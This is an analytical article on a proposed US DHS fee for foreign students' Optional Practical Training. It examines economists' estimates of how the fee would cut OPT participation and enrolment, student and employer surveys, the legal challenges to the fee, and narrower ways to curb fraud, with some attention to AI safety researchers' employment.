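According to the Institute for Progress, DHS assumes that the fee will not change how many foreign students enrol. Shen writes that in every scenario DHS modelled, STEM OPT participation also stays the same and only non-STEM participation falls. DHS reasons that three years of work for $100,000 is better value than one year for $70,000. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that anyone would pay either amount.

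The assumption that the number of STEM graduates on OPT won't change also conflicts with DHS's own reasons for the fee. DHS wants "a smaller pool of participants", and if the number stays the same, the fee would do little to reduce fraud among these graduates.

Past changes suggest that if the fee reduced OPT, enrolment would also fall, but by a much smaller percentage. Clemens considers the 2008 extension and the 2003 cut in the H-1B cap, which removed about two-thirds of the places and reduced foreign enrolment by 10%. From such cases he estimates that a 10% loss of OPT opportunities lowers enrolment by 1% to 2%. By his formula, if the fee halved OPT, enrolment would fall by 7% to 13%.

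### Why the forecasts run from 23% to 99%

The Institute for Progress writes that the fee could reduce OPT participation by 23% to 99%. The range comes from Clemens's paper and seems to combine his lowest and highest results for master's graduates. He calculated what would happen if one party had to pay the full $100,000:

| Who pays | Fall in OPT after a bachelor's | Fall in OPT after a master's |
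|---|---|---|
| Students | At least 11% | At least 24% |
| Employers | 43% to 73% | 43% to 73% |
| Universities | 46% | 99% |

Clemens first estimated how foreign students respond to tuition. Popular universities can charge more, so comparing prices with enrolment would be misleading. Instead, he used differences in public universities' fees that their funding, size, in-state tuition and other characteristics did not explain. He found that a 10% higher price reduces the number of foreign master's graduates by about 3%.

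Clemens then added the OPT fee to the price of the degree. For a master's that costs $60,000 in tuition, a $100,000 fee multiplies the price by 2.67. With his elasticity of −0.29, the share of students who remain is 2.67^−0.29, or 75%, a loss of a quarter. He treats this loss as a minimum because people who already have their degree would be paying $100,000 for the work permission alone, so more of them would probably refuse.

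He assumed that a university would stop recommending a student once the fee exceeded its entire surplus from teaching that student. He puts the average surplus at $13,735 a year for a master's student (about $27,000 over two years) and $22,969 a year for an undergraduate (about $92,000 over four). Hardly any master's programme makes a surplus of $100,000 per student, which explains the 99%.

Clemens took his estimates of how employers' H-1B hiring would respond to higher costs mostly from a newer paper by Borjas. A charge of $33,333 a year is 30% of the average H-1B salary of $112,600. With an elasticity of −4, the middle of his range, employers would still make 1.30^−4, or 35%, of their H-1B hires.

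The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows who would pay. The 99% result is the least realistic, because it assumes that universities cannot recover any of the money. A student, an employer and a university could split the fee, and an OPT job would survive if it was worth at least $100,000 to the three of them together. OPT should then fall less than if any one of them had to pay everything. Students with no savings and employers with fixed budgets would limit how much of the fee could be shared.

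None of the three calculations covers PhDs. Clemens left them out because universities and grants usually fund their degrees, and because they have other ways to stay, such as the O-1. A PhD who took a cap-exempt H-1B instead of OPT would count as a lost OPT participant but would still be working in the US. Among safety researchers with doctorates, OPT participation could therefore fall sharply while the number working in the US fell much less.

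The fee's effect would also depend on salary. If the elasticity of −4 applied to AI safety jobs, the fee would cut OPT hiring by about 36% at a salary of $280,000 and by about 62% at $120,000. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they suggest that large AI companies would keep hiring foreign graduates, while smaller employers without a cap exemption would mostly stop.

The Institute for Progress also estimates that the fee would reduce annual GDP by $362 billion after ten years. This figure averages several scenarios, so it is no more certain than the forecasts of how many people would leave. Clemens's work is not entirely independent of the think tank's, because he wrote *Brain Freeze* (2026) with Neufeld and Nice, who both work there.

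### What students say they would do

The think tank's other forecast comes from its survey of current F-1 students and recent graduates. Under fees like the proposed ones, respondents were 40% to 80% less likely to say they would try to stay in the US. For STEM graduates, the range was 40% to 82%.

In an earlier survey reported by NAFSA, 49% of PhD students who had been likely to stay said they would be unlikely to try if the government abolished OPT, as did 57% of master's students. A fee should not deter more people than abolition, since anyone who won't pay it is in the same position as if OPT did not exist. Yet the top of the range for the fee, 80%, is well above both figures. The surveys used different questions and samples, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is a reason to doubt the 80%.

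Survey answers can be misleading even when respondents aren't lying. Students who dislike a policy may use the survey to protest against it. Someone who imagines paying $100,000 personally will answer differently from someone whose employer would pay half. It is also easier to say in a survey that you would leave than to actually leave, which means giving up a job and perhaps a relationship.

How a survey recruits people also affects its results. Professional science societies distributed the questionnaire for Institute for Progress and NAFSA's *Surveys on International Talent Pipelines* (2025), and 1,039 graduate students and postdocs answered. Students worried about their visas had more reason to respond than those who weren't.

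Evidence about employers' intentions has the same problem. In Institute for Progress' *Survey of Companies and Universities on $100K Duty* (2026), the median company expected to cut its H-1B petitions by 77.5% if each new one cost $100,000, but only nine of the 17 companies contacted answered. Shen has better evidence, based on what employers did. Petitions for new H-1B workers abroad fell by more than 90% after Trump imposed his $100,000 payment. But employers could avoid that payment by hiring someone already in the country, so part of the drop may only show that they switched. The OPT fee would be harder to avoid for a company that wanted a new foreign graduate.

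### Whether DHS can charge the fee

DHS bases the fee on its general authority to run the immigration system and on its power to set the time and conditions of a student's stay, a power the appeals court recognised in 2022.

Opponents reply that the charge is a tax, which only Congress can impose. Clemens points to two laws that limit fees for student programmes and immigration applications to what those services cost the government. Earlier student fees followed this principle. DHS's *Adjusting Program Fees for the Student and Exchange Visitor Program* (2018) proposed raising the price of a school certification petition from $1,700 to $3,000 to recover the programme's costs.

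The OPT fee is not based on such a calculation. According to the Institute for Progress, DHS chose an amount "comparable to the fee for H-1B visas" so that employers would not use OPT to avoid that fee. Shen adds that the money would go into the Treasury's general fund rather than towards investigating fraud. In June, Judge Sorokin struck down the first H-1B fee partly because it intruded on Congress's power to tax, and the same reasoning could apply to the OPT fee.

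DHS can answer that a presidential proclamation imposed the H-1B payment, whereas DHS is setting a condition on a programme it created. The 2022 decision gives this argument some support, but the conditions in that case governed how long graduates could work and what training they received. A flat charge that raises money from every university, whether or not its students have done anything wrong, looks much more like a tax.

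Opponents can also challenge DHS's reasoning, because agencies must explain their decisions and consider less burdensome alternatives. Shen argues that DHS never explains why it needs $70,000 and not a smaller sum, and that it ignores students and employers who made plans under the existing rules. The contradiction between an unchanged number of STEM graduates and a smaller, cleaner programme would help anyone who sues. DHS did invite comments this time, so it avoided the mistake that led to the loss of the 2008 extension.

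### Narrower ways to stop fraud

The simplest alternative is to act against the suspect employers. The Institute for Progress suggests new rules that would bar them from OPT without affecting the other 97% of participants. DHS would need to choose its warning signs carefully, because a genuine safety group, like a shell company, may be six months old and registered at its founder's home. Hundreds of students at one home address would be a far better warning sign than the company's age.

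DHS could also apply some of the STEM OPT conditions to the first year of OPT. Fake employers would be harder to set up if every employer had to use E-Verify, sign a training plan and allow site visits, and requiring comparable pay would address the complaint about wages. Honest employers would have to do some paperwork instead of paying $70,000. But the conditions would also rule out much of the flexible work that initial OPT now allows, including independent research on a grant and some stipend-funded fellowships. Ending the payroll-tax exemption would take an act of Congress.

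A fee is a poor way to tell real jobs from fake ones, because a student with rich parents can pay it whether the job is real or not. According to *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* (Alonso, 2026), the American Council on Education told DHS that the fee would create a "pay-to-play" system and could even encourage fraud.

### The rule's status in December 2026

The public had until 9 November to comment, and DHS received nearly 9,000 comments. Dozens of universities wrote that they could not afford the fee. Boston University's president and provost objected (BU Today, *BU Leaders Object to Proposed Fee for International Students Seeking US Work*, 2026), as did a group of scientific and other organisations including the biology institute AIBS (2026). DHS doesn't have to follow majority opinion, but it must respond to significant objections before it issues a final rule. It does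 not appear to have issued one by early December.

Major rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication. If DHS published this one in January 2027, it could apply from March, soon after students graduating in May can first apply for OPT. Alonso reports that students whom USCIS has approved before the fee takes effect will not have to pay. It is less certain whether the fee would apply to students with a recommendation but no decision, though their university would already have passed the point at which it falls due. A May graduate therefore has good reason to ask their DSO for a recommendation as soon as the window opens on 20 February. Even then, their university would presumably owe $30,000 when they applied for STEM OPT in 2028.
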